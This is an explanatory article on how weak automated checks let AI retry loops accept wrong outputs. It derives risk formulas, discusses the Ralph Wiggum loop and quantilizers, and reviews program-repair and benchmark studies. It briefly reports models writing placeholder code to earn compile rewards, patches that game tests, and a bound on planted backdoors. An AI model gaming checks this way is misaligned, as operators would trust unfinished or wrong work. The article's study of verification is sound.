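# How strong automated checks must be before an AI can safely retry until it passes

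## Retry loops, automated checks and what "strong" means

A retry loop prompts an AI system for an output, runs an automated check on it, and prompts the system again if the output fails. The loop ends when an output passes or the attempts run out. Programmers use such loops to have language models write code without a person reading every draft, and researchers use them to search for mathematical proofs. The weak point is the check, because if it passes some wrong outputs, the loop will sometimes stop on one of them and the run will look exactly like a success.

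The problem predates current coding tools. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which studied sampling a model many times on the same problem, warned that unit tests are less thorough than proof checkers and can pass wrong code or fail correct code. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of software development in general as a loop in which a developer or an agent revises the code until an evaluator passes it, while the requirements and the evaluator stay fixed.

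### One loop, step by step

Suppose someone wants a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value once the list is sorted, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The check consists of two unit tests, short programs that call the function on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. The function must return 2 for the list 3, 1, 2 and 5 for a list containing only 5.

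The loop sends the model a prompt describing the task, and the model returns a candidate, meaning one output submitted to the check. The first candidate takes the middle element without sorting the list, so for 3, 1, 2 it returns 1. A test fails, and the check rejects the candidate. The loop can then send the same prompt again, which makes the retries independent, or add the error message, which makes them adaptive. The second candidate sorts the list before taking the middle element. It returns 2 and 5, both tests pass, and the loop stops.

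The second candidate is also wrong. For 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3, but the median is 2.5. Neither test uses a list of even length, so the check could not catch the error.

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) documents a similar case from a real repair. In Django, a Python framework for websites, a "flush" command that should force waiting text out to the screen had no effect. The official test writes text, flushes, writes again, and then checks whether the underlying stream was flushed at any point. A Qwen model's patch passed this test by making every write trigger a flush, but the flush command itself still did nothing. The patch also broke output objects that can write but cannot flush, which had worked until then.

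A loop also needs a rule for when to give up, usually a retry cap (N), the largest number of attempts it may make. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) gives an example with three named end states: success, no progress for two rounds, and no turns left. A wrong output can get through only when the loop ends in success, because only then does it deliver an output that the check has accepted.

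### The Ralph Wiggum loop

The best-known everyday instance comes from the developer Geoffrey Huntley, who named it after the hapless boy in *The Simpsons*. In Huntley's *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, which shiqimei dates to July 2025, the technique in its purest form is one line of Bash, a command language:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The line feeds a file of instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and waits for the agent to finish. It repeats this forever, starting the agent with an empty memory each time. Only the files on disk carry over between passes, mainly the code, the specifications and a to-do list. Huntley has the agent do one item per pass.

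That line contains no check, so the agent checks its work only because the instructions tell it to run the tests for the code it has just changed and to commit the change when they pass. Huntley calls the tools that reject bad code "back pressure", and he writes that almost anything can provide it if it runs fast, including type systems, static analysers and security scanners. He used the loop to build a new programming language, but the agent kept writing placeholder code. He attributes this to models having learned to pursue a reward for code that compiles. He responded by adding an emphatic instruction against placeholders and running more passes to find them. He also says he would not use the technique on an existing code base.

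The loop went viral in the last weeks of 2025, according to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026). Other versions specify steps that the one-line version leaves to the prompt. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a cycle in which, in each iteration, the agent picks a task, implements it, runs tests and type checks, and commits the change only if they pass. The cycle ends when the tasks or the permitted iterations run out. A loop script from an Apache project has no iteration limit by default, but the user can set one, such as 20. *BenchmarkAnything* (2026) uses a Ralph loop to turn software repositories into test programs for chip simulators, and lets an iteration end only when the program links correctly, runs without crashing and completes the part of the run that matters.

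### What a pass establishes

Unit tests run the candidate on chosen inputs, and a pass shows only that the results matched the expected ones for those inputs in that environment. To check a bug fix, benchmark builders look for tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains this practice for a benchmark of real GitHub issues. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls extra tests one-sided evidence because they can disprove a candidate but can't prove it correct.

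Type checkers and static analysers read the code without running it. When a program passes a type checker, it means, roughly, that no part of the program gives text to an operation that needs a number. When it passes a static analyser, the tool has found none of the faulty patterns on its list. Neither tool checks the program against a statement of what it is for, and both median functions above would pass.

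A model judge is a language model that reads the candidate and gives a verdict, so a pass shows only that the judge found no fault. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined wrong approvals by eight models. The most common cause, at 37%, was a bug the judge had missed. The judges were also more likely to overrate code written by models than code written by people, which is a problem for a loop whose candidates all come from a model.

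Proof checkers verify a machine-readable proof that a mathematical statement holds or that a program meets a formal specification. A pass covers every input. In Lean, a widely used proof language, a small kernel only checks finished proofs, so a bug in the tools that search for a proof cannot make a false theorem pass. But the Lean manual distinguishes honest attempts from malicious ones and advises extra precautions against malicious ones.

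Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, class proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers, which never accept a wrong answer, and unit tests and model judges as imperfect ones. The oracle label fits theorem proving, where the statement is itself the goal, better than software, where somebody has to write the specification. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify security software. In one component, the agent swapped two fields when deriving an encryption key. Every proof obligation was still proved, because none covered the order of the fields. The fault surfaced only when the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

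### The basic rates

"Correct" and "wrong" describe whether an output meets the needs of the people who set the task, not whether it passes the check. Krentsel and colleagues likewise define a false acceptance as the evaluator accepting code that violates the stakeholders' intent under some relevant condition.

The solve rate (p) is the probability that a single attempt at a given task is correct. The true acceptance rate (t) is the probability that the check accepts a correct candidate, and the false acceptance rate (f) is the probability that it accepts a wrong one from this generator on this task. For example, suppose a generator makes 1,000 independent attempts at one task, with p = 30% and f = 5%. For simplicity, this example assumes that the check accepts every correct candidate (t = 100%).

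| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check accepts | 300 | 35 | 335 |
| Check rejects | 0 | 665 | 665 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The accepted error share is the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong, here 35 out of 335, or 10.4%. In general it equals (1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f). In this example it is about twice the 5% false acceptance rate because it divides the 35 accepted errors by the number of accepted outputs, while the false acceptance rate divides them by the number of wrong candidates. A check that lets through 5% of errors therefore does not ensure that 95% of accepted outputs are good.

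Per-task risk is the probability that a loop run on one task ends by accepting a wrong output. It is measured over all runs, including those that accept nothing. With one attempt at this task, the risk is 35 in 1,000, or 3.5%, and further attempts raise it.

Papers use different terms for these quantities. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) calls t and f the true and false positive rates. *AetherCode* (2025), a competition programming benchmark, reports the true negative rate, which is 1 − f. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports recall, which is t, and precision, which is one minus the accepted error share. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports the share of inputs that exit a pool of retries with a wrong answer, which amounts to the per-task risk averaged over tasks.

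### Three meanings of "strong"

Engineers often call a test suite strong when it exercises much of the program. The usual measure is coverage, the share of the program's statements or branches that the tests execute. They also call a suite strong when it detects deliberate faults. To measure this, they make copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) uses line coverage, branch coverage and mutation score to grade the test suites that language models write.

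A check can also be strong in the sense that it rejects the wrong outputs this particular generator produces, so f is low. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) uses strength in this sense. It compares methods of improving a model's answers at four levels of strength, using artificial verifiers that reject 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the incorrect solutions sampled for a problem.

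The median function shows that a test suite can have full coverage and detect deliberate faults yet still accept wrong code. The two tests execute all of the second candidate, so coverage is 100%. The suite also detects the deliberate faults, since a test fails if the sorting step is deleted or the chosen position is shifted by one. It still accepts the candidate because the error is a missing branch for even-length lists. If most of the model's wrong attempts contain this same mistake, f is close to 100%.

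Whether a retry loop is safe depends only on how reliably the check rejects the generator's own wrong outputs, because those are the only wrong outputs the loop submits to it. Coverage and mutation score matter to the extent that they predict that reliability.

Some recent work directly measures how well test suites reject wrong code. *AetherCode* runs each suite on a large collection of correct and incorrect submissions, rather than judging it by its number of tests, as earlier work tended to do. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) adds an all-or-nothing measure of whether a suite rejects every known wrong solution to a problem. *QTestBench* (2026), which grades model-written tests for quantum programs, separately measures whether a suite accepts correct code, catches bugs that models actually make, and catches injected faults. But known wrong solutions are only a stand-in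 for the mistakes a model will make, so a suite that catches every mistake made by human contestants may miss one that a particular model makes constantly.

### Too strict, too lenient, and safe

A check can be too lenient or too strict. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* gives examples of both: incomplete tests accept wrong code, and over-specific tests, such as ones that demand an exact error message, reject correct code. When a check rejects correct work, the AI wastes attempts.

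Checks written by AI models sometimes accept incorrect solutions and sometimes reject correct ones, and the more common error differs between studies. In *QTestBench*, the model-written tests were better at accepting correct code than at rejecting incorrect code, although two of the five models wrote tests so strict that they rejected much of the trusted reference code. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *VerifierBench*, where 19 models wrote checks for 222 agent tasks. When run on thousands of hidden solutions, the models' checks accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of the valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the invalid ones. Most of the wrong rejections in the records they analysed came from checks that rejected every solution to a task. In one banking task, a check written by GPT-6 Astra rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations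 left out a harmless, permitted query. A high rejection rate alone is therefore poor evidence of quality, since a check that rejects everything also rejects every invalid solution.

Stroebl and colleagues consider wrong rejections the lesser problem, because one can generate more candidates until a correct one passes. That is right when f is zero, but when f is above zero, rejecting correct candidates raises the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the check in the table accepted only 30% of the correct candidates, 90 correct outputs would pass alongside the same 35 wrong ones, and that share would rise from 10.4% to 28%.

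A loop is safe when its per-task risk stays below a limit, which depends on the harm an accepted error would do. Stroebl and colleagues express this as the ratio of the harm from a wrong output to the benefit of a correct one. They tried ratios from 0 to 8 and note that the ratio can be far above 1 for security-sensitive code, where a bug may let attackers in. The single-attempt loop above, with its risk of 3.5%, might be acceptable for a throwaway script whose author will look at the result anyway. For code that moves money between accounts, the limit might be one in 100,000, and the loop's risk would be 3,500 times that even without retries.

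## How retries turn a small error rate into accepted errors

In the example with a 30% solve rate and a 5% false acceptance rate, a loop limited to one attempt accepts a wrong output 3.5% of the time. More attempts raise that risk. A short derivation shows by how much, assuming that retries are independent and that p, t and f stay fixed throughout the run.

### The first accepted candidate

On each attempt, the candidate is correct and passes the check with probability a = tp, or is wrong but still passes with probability b = f(1 − p). Otherwise the check rejects it and the loop tries again. Each attempt therefore passes and ends the loop with probability s = a + b.

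For the loop to stop on a wrong output at attempt j, the check must reject the first j − 1 candidates and then accept a wrong one. That sequence has probability (1 − s)^(j − 1) × b. Adding up these probabilities for every attempt from 1 to the retry cap N gives a geometric series, whose sum is the per-task risk:

per-task risk = (b/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, b/s, is the accepted error share for this task, and it does not depend on N. The second is the probability that the loop accepts an output within N attempts. On a single task with fixed rates, an output accepted at the hundredth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one accepted at the first, and retries raise the risk only by making the loop more likely to accept something.

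With p = 0.3, t = 1 and f = 0.05, a is 0.3, b is 0.035 and s is 0.335. The accepted error share is 10.4%, as in the earlier table. The risk of accepting an error rises from 3.5% with one attempt to 9.1% with up to five, and approaches 10.4% as the cap rises. Without a cap, the average number of attempts is 1/s, or about three.

Now suppose the same check is used on a harder task, which the generator solves in only 1% of attempts. Then a is 0.01 and b is 0.0495, so 83% of accepted outputs are wrong. The check still rejects 95% of wrong candidates, but the generator now produces 99 wrong candidates for each correct one, and about five of those 99 pass.

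The ratio of accepted wrong outputs to accepted correct ones makes the two influences easy to separate:

b/a = ((1 − p)/p) × (f/t)

The first factor depends on the generator and the second on the check. In both examples the check cuts the odds of error by a factor of 20. That leaves about 10% of accepted outputs wrong when the odds start at 7 to 3, but about 83% wrong when they start at 99 to 1.

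*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the matching formula for the chance of success, (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N). In the paper's setting, the system draws all N candidates and submits a random one of those that passed. This gives the same result as stopping at the first pass, because independent candidates arrive in random order. As N grows, the chance of success approaches a/s, and more computing power cannot raise it above that limit.

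### Tasks the generator cannot solve

A task may be beyond the model's ability, its specification may contradict itself, or the prompt may leave out something the solution needs. In these cases p is zero, every accepted output is wrong, and the risk becomes 1 − (1 − f)^N. If f is 1%, a loop allowed 100 attempts accepts a wrong output 63% of the time.

The table compares the per-task risk for three tasks, all with t = 100% and f = 5%.

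| Retry cap (N) | Solve rate 30% | Solve rate 1% | Solve rate 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 38.1% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 10.4% | 79.3% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 10.4% | 83.0% | 99.4% |

The three tasks look almost equally risky with one attempt, but with 50 the risk on the unsolvable task is nearly nine times the risk on the first task. The cap on attempts hardly matters for a task that the generator often solves, because a correct candidate usually ends the loop early. On an unsolvable task, only a false acceptance or the cap can end the loop.

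The risk is never more than N × f, because each attempt adds at most f to it. For unsolvable tasks, N × f is also a good estimate of the risk when it is small. At f = 0.01% and N = 100, for example, the bound is 1% and the exact risk is 0.995%. Iyengar shows that, across a whole population of tasks, an imperfect check lowers the success rate by at most N times the average f compared with a check that never accepts a wrong output. A loop with few attempts and a good check therefore performs almost as if the check were perfect. This can give false confidence to someone who tests with a cap of 3 attempts and then deploys with a cap of 300.

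### Giving up, and chains of loops

These formulas assume that the loop delivers nothing when it reaches the cap. Some loops instead deliver their last candidate even though the check rejected it. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calculates the risk of that policy. In the example with a 30% solve rate and a cap of three, the probability of delivering a wrong output is 7.4% if the loop gives up at the cap and 37% if it delivers the last candidate.

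Agents often run many loops in a row, each step building on the output the previous step accepted. For one step, Theorem 5 of Zhao and colleagues gives the same error probability, b/s, and the same average number of attempts, 1/s. If a single accepted error spoils everything after it, and every step has the same rates, a chain of n steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − b/s)^n. With an error probability of 10.4% per step, a chain of ten steps fails 67% of the time, and with 1% per step, a chain of 100 fails 63% of the time.

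The theorem assumes no limit on retries, so every step eventually accepts something. It also assumes that attempts are independent, but a corollary lets the checks within one attempt depend on each other in any way. A team that runs a test suite, a type checker and a model judge on each candidate can therefore treat them as one check, as long as it measures how often wrong candidates pass all three.

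### Why later acceptances are worse

The share of accepted answers that are wrong stays constant on a single task however many retries are allowed, but across many tasks of different difficulty it rises with the number of retries. This happens even though no attempt uses information from earlier ones.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, the generator has an 80% chance per attempt of solving each of 800 tasks and can never solve the other 200. The check accepts every correct candidate and 5% of wrong ones. The table gives the expected numbers at selected attempts.

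| Attempt | Easy tasks still open | Unsolvable tasks still open | Outputs accepted | Of these, wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 658.0 | 18.0 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 152 | 190 | 132.6 | 11.0 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 28.9 | 180.5 | 32.4 | 9.3 | 28.7% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 162.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 91% |

The loop finishes the easy tasks quickly, mostly with correct answers. It finishes an unsolvable task only when the check accepts a wrong answer, which happens for a few tasks each round. By the fifth attempt, almost every remaining task is unsolvable, so almost every output that passes is wrong. Across all attempts up to a cap of N, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is about 3% at N = 1, 10% at N = 10 and 20% at N = 50. This share can't exceed 21%, which it reaches once the loop has accepted an output for every task.

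A rejection is therefore evidence that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, fitted to results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The check accepts a quarter of wrong candidates. By Bayes' rule, one rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, and a second raises it to 97%. On the third attempt, an accepted error (21%) is already more likely than an accepted correct answer (15%).

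Real tasks vary this much. Iyengar looked at 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Llama 3 8B's average solve rate on these problems is 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. With the measured solve rates, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Newer models also have uneven error rates. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on chains of arithmetic steps and found that the rate of wrong samples varied sharply between points in the chains, so one pooled rate did not describe the data.

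The number of attempts an output took can therefore help operators decide which outputs to review. In the example above, a reviewer who looked only at outputs accepted on the third attempt or later would inspect fewer than a fifth of all acceptances and find most of the errors.

### Bounds on rare and dangerous outputs

Sometimes the main concern is one rare and especially harmful kind of error, such as code containing a backdoor. Let e be the probability that a single attempt produces such an output. Two bounds limit how much independent retries can magnify this probability, and neither requires knowing how the check handles such outputs.

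The first concerns a whole run. The loop can accept an output of this kind only if at least one of its N attempts produces one. The probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities for each attempt, so the probability that the run ends with such an output is at most Ne.

The second concerns accepted outputs. The probability that an attempt produces an output of this kind and that the output passes is e′, which cannot exceed e. By the same reasoning that gave b/s, the fraction of accepted outputs that are of this kind is e′/s, which is at most e/s. It reaches e/s in the worst case, when the check passes every output of this kind, for instance because no test covers them.

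Suppose a model plants a security hole in one attempt per million. If each run is capped at 100 attempts, at most one run in 10,000 ends with an output that has the hole. If the check accepts 2% of all candidates, at most one accepted output in 20,000 has the hole, which is 50 times the rate per attempt.

For ordinary errors, the bounds are usually too loose to help. On the task with a 1% solve rate, e for "any wrong output" is 0.99 and s is about 0.06, so e/s is far above 1 and rules nothing out. Ne also holds for averages over many tasks, but e/s must be applied to each task separately, because a kind of output that is rare overall may be concentrated in tasks where s is tiny. If the generator learns from rejections, e can grow from one attempt to the next.

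### Quantilizers

AI safety researchers studied the same arithmetic before coding agents existed. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. The idea is that the very highest scores often come from strange actions that exploit a flaw in the scoring, and those actions are rare in the base distribution.

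*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states formally that a quantilizer picks any given action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Its expected harm is also at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. According to MIRI, choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as following the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

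An uncapped retry loop is a quantilizer if its check accepts exactly the top fraction q of candidates by some score. The generator supplies the base distribution, s corresponds to q, and e/s is the quantilizer's bound.

The designer of a quantilizer chooses q, but in a retry loop s depends on the check and the task. On hard tasks, where the generator is least competent, s may be one in 10,000, so the magnification can reach 10,000-fold. A cap of N attempts limits this, because the probability that a run ends in a given kind of output cannot exceed N times that output's base rate.

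Carey shows that the guarantee also requires limits on the base distribution's average hidden harm and on how much good the score can overlook. If the score can overlook unlimited good and unlimited harm, only imitating the base distribution keeps any guarantee. Because of the first condition, the bounds for a retry loop are only as reassuring as the generator's behaviour without a check. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. In a chain of n loops the factors can multiply, making a particular sequence of n outputs up to (1/s)^n times as likely as in the base distribution.

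Carey also tested the idea in three simulated environments, two movement tasks and a pinball game, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. In all three, agents trained to maximise a flawed score got high scores by unwanted means. The quantilizers did better than those agents on the true measure of performance, but clearly beat plain imitation in only one environment.

### What happened on coding benchmarks

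Stroebl and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured these effects with real unit tests. They checked candidate solutions against the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python tasks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ extend these benchmarks with many more tests, and a candidate that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as an accepted error.

They collected at least 200 samples per task from each model on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+. They removed tasks where the two test suites contradicted each other or the extended suite seemed faulty, which left 150 tasks in HumanEval+ and 321 in MBPP+. They treated any candidate that passed all the extended tests as correct. If some of those candidates were wrong, the true error shares are higher than reported.

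Among outputs that passed the tests, a larger share were wrong when the model was weaker. The relationship was close to linear across several model families, and tasks with poor original tests caused most of it. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a solution that wrongly rounded decimals down to whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Accepted errors also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct solutions did.

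The paper derives a ceiling on accuracy from these shares. With unlimited retries, a weak model's accuracy approaches the fraction of its accepted outputs that are correct. If a stronger model's first-attempt accuracy is above that ceiling, the weaker model cannot match it by retrying against the same tests. Several models in the study had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

A check can also fail when it guides a search instead of judging finished outputs. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that using a verifier to select promising partial solutions works better than repeated sampling when there are few samples but worse when there are many. This is partly because the verifier sometimes wrongly rejects every path that leads to a correct answer.

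### How many attempts are worth making

Stroebl and colleagues used their ratio of harm to benefit to find the best cap on attempts, scoring a run that accepted nothing as zero. They shuffled the 200 samples for each task 1,000 times and averaged the reward for every cap. When the harm from an error was four times the benefit of a correct output, and computing time was ignored, the best cap was five or fewer for all four models tested, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. In their theoretical model, a ratio of 10 made the best cap zero for almost every language model, meaning it was better not to use the language model at all.

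The best cap on attempts is finite because, in practice, the task's difficulty is unknown and each rejection makes a hard task more likely. If an accepted error does c times as much harm as a correct output does good, one more attempt on a task with known rates is worth a − cb on average. That value is the same at every attempt, so with known rates the best policy would be either to continue forever or never to start. When the difficulty is unknown, another attempt is worthwhile only while the share of errors among outputs accepted at that attempt is below 1/(1 + c), which is 20% for c = 4. In the mix of easy and unsolvable tasks above, that share is 8.3% at the second attempt and 28.7% at the third, so the best cap is two.

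The paper's specific caps should not guide anyone today, because its models date from 2024 or earlier, the strongest is GPT-4o, and the tasks are short functions. Even among those models, the error share rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B and only gradually for Code Llama, a difference the researchers could not explain. A newer model will solve more of these tasks on the first attempt, but people will also give it harder ones, and the same pattern will return when it can solve some tasks but not others. People also wrote the original tests, an advantage that many real loops lack. The researchers note that tests written by models could widen the gap, but they left the question open.

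### Stronger generators can make a check weaker

In October 2026, Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval samples that Stroebl and colleagues had released and measured the false acceptance rate. Across 17 models, the rate rose with capability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open-weight chat model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between accuracy and false acceptance was 0.97, where 1 means identical orderings. The correlation was 0.95 for ten models on MBPP+, and three models on CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems, showed the same ordering.

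Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two papers measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the accepted error share, which falls as models improve, while Iyengar uses it to mean the false acceptance rate, which rises.

A stronger model's wrong outputs can pass a check more often even though a smaller share of its accepted outputs are wrong. Suppose a weak model solves 10% of attempts and its wrong outputs pass 1.5% of the time, while a strong model solves 90% and its wrong outputs pass 31% of the time. If every correct output passes, about 12% of the weak model's accepted outputs are wrong, against 3% for the strong model, because the strong model makes far fewer errors. Its errors probably pass more often because its wrong programs handle ordinary inputs and fail only in unusual cases, which short test suites tend to leave out.

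When a team upgrades its generator but keeps its tests, a false acceptance rate measured with the old model may be several times too low for the new one. This underestimate is most dangerous on tasks that the new model cannot solve, because the risk there depends only on f and N. Iyengar reused existing samples, so the result does not show how far the trend continues in current models.

Adjusting the pass mark can partly fix the problem for checks that give a score, but not for unit tests that only pass or fail. Iyengar compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 using 19 reward models (models trained to score answers). At a fixed pass mark, the larger generator's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller one's under 16 of the 19 reward models. Resetting the mark so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed reduced that number to 9.

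False acceptance also varies greatly between tasks. On CodeContests it was zero for most problems and high for a few. A low average can hide a few tasks on which almost any plausible wrong answer passes, and on those tasks a retry loop will quickly produce a wrong answer that is accepted.

Iyengar's main contribution is a method for allocating a computing budget, using a small sample of outputs with known correctness. It came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan chosen in hindsight. But the method maximises the rate of correct outputs and treats a wrong output as no worse than no output. By that standard, an extra attempt never hurts on a task with fixed rates. A team whose accepted errors do real damage also needs the penalty for accepted errors from Stroebl and colleagues.

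### Rerunning a flaky check

The retries discussed so far each check a new candidate. Teams also rerun a failed check on the same candidate, which can look the same in a log. They do this because some checks are flaky, meaning they give different results on identical code. A test may depend on timing, a network connection or random numbers, and a model judge's output may vary between runs.

Generating a new candidate gives the loop another chance at a correct output, but rerunning the check on the same candidate doesn't change whether that candidate is correct. A loop that reruns the check until it passes can therefore accept a wrong candidate that passed by chance.

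Suppose one run of a check accepts a correct candidate 90% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, and the verdicts of separate runs are independent. If the loop runs the check up to five times on each candidate and stops at the first pass, it accepts nearly every correct candidate, but also 22.6% of wrong ones. If 30% of candidates are correct, the share of accepted candidates that are wrong rises from 11.5% with one run to 34.5% with up to five. With unlimited reruns, every candidate eventually passes, so 70% of accepted candidates are wrong, the same share as with no check.

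Jarmak avoids this with a rule for coding agents that makes every verdict final and lets a rejected candidate return only as a new candidate with a new identity. If the test machine crashes before there is a verdict, it is reasonable to run the test again. The log should record crashes and rejections separately.

Repeated runs can also make a check stricter if the loop accepts a candidate only when all of them pass. Zhao and colleagues show that, with independent verdicts, each additional required pass multiplies the odds that an accepted candidate is wrong by f/t, so it helps whenever f is below t. In the example, requiring two passes lowers the accepted error share from 11.5% to 0.7%. But the loop also rejects more correct candidates, and the average number of attempts rises from 3.3 to 4.1.

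That improvement depends on wrong candidates failing at random. Zhao and colleagues also consider candidates that each have their own probability of passing, in which case the gain can be much smaller. The median function that mishandles lists of even length passes its two tests on every run, so requiring a hundred passes would not exclude it.

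## Wrong outputs that passed: program repair, benchmarks and coding agents

Researchers ran retry loops against test suites well before language models could write useful code. In automated program repair, a tool takes a faulty program that fails at least one test in its suite and tries small edits until a version passes every test. Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes all the tests and "correct" only if it really fixes the fault. The best-known early tool, GenProg, deletes lines or copies them from elsewhere in the same program, then creates new variants from those that pass more tests. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source C programs.

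### Patches that delete the problem

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked those patches and found that GenProg had correctly fixed 2 of the 105 bugs. Only 5 of its 414 reported patches were correct, so the accepted error share was 98.8%.

Many of the test scripts did not check the program's output. For libtiff, an image-file library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only the exit code, a number that shows whether a program finished normally. The PHP test script ran on the same interpreter that GenProg had just edited, so a patch that crashed the interpreter could count as a pass. When Qi and colleagues compared the outputs properly, only 110 of the 414 patches passed.

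Better scripts alone would not have made GenProg reliable, because 105 of those 110 patches were still wrong. The test inputs exercised too little of each program. Often, the only test that used a feature was the one that triggered its fault, so removing the feature made the test pass. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion or an early exit. One of them left PHP unable to set elements of an associative array to integers.

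Qi and colleagues built Kali, a repair tool that can only remove functionality, to see how much GenProg's elaborate search contributed. Kali deletes a line or block, forces an "if" statement to take the same branch every time, or makes a function return early. On the same bugs, with the test scripts corrected, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

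They also repeated every GenProg run that had produced a wrong patch, using corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed the known wrong patches. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. They added two more tests that ruled those out, and the next rerun produced no patches. The stronger tests kept the wrong patches from passing, which helps anyone who would have installed them, but did not make GenProg any better at repair.

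One likely reason is that GenProg could not express most of the correct patches. A later tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's search space. Another possible reason is that most bugs had only one failing test, so the number of tests passed could not measure partial progress toward a fix. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports a similar result for 224 Java bugs. Adding generated tests could change which patch a tool produced but was not effective at turning wrong patches into correct ones.

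### How rare correct patches are

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) counted the patches available to two stronger tools, SPR and Prophet. Long and Rinard used 69 of the 105 bugs, because the other 36 had turned out to be deliberate changes to the software. For each bug they built 16 search spaces, varying how many statements the tool could edit and what kinds of edit it could make.

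For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the search spaces contained a correct patch. For most of the others there was at most one, and there were never more than four. Wrong patches that passed the tests were far more common. In twelve hours of searching, the tools typically found hundreds of times as many passing patches as correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times.

PHP was the exception, with only tens of plausible patches for each correct one. For three PHP bugs, every plausible patch was correct. Long and Rinard credit PHP's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, compared with 773 in the next largest suite in the study. The gap is what we would expect if larger suites reject more wrong patches, though PHP is only one program and may differ in other ways.

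Widening the search led Prophet to fix fewer bugs correctly. In its standard configuration, the search space contained correct patches for 19 bugs, and the first patch to pass was correct for 15 of them. The largest search space contained correct patches for 24 bugs, but the first patch to pass was correct for only 6. Of the other 18 bugs, Prophet ran out of time on 7, and a wrong patch passed first on 11.

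The order in which a tool tries candidates therefore matters a lot. Prophet, which ranks candidates with a statistical model trained on patches by human developers, fixed 15 bugs correctly. SPR, which ranks the same candidates with hand-written rules, fixed 11. GenProg, whose search is little better than random, fixed 1. A language model has also learned what human code looks like, which helps explain how coding agents can do so much better than GenProg against the same kind of tests. But they do better because they make fewer wrong attempts, and a wrong attempt can still pass the tests as easily as before.

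### Overfitting to the visible tests

Labelling a patch right or wrong doesn't show how much damage a wrong one does. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured this damage on 998 faulty versions of six short C programs, submitted by students as homework. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the specification, and the researchers generated the other with KLEE, a program-analysis tool, so that it executed every branch of the instructor's solution. The repair tools used the instructor's suite, and the generated suite was held out to check their patches.

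The median GenProg patch passed every visible test but only 75% of the held-out ones. Patches overfitted more when the repair tools had only a sample of the instructor's tests. When a program passed most of its tests before repair, the tools tended to break more held-out tests than they fixed. The same could happen in a retry loop on mature code, where nearly all the tests pass at the start.

When Smith and colleagues swapped the two suites, making patches against the generated tests and checking them on the instructor's tests, the patches did much worse, even though the generated suite covered every branch of the reference solution.

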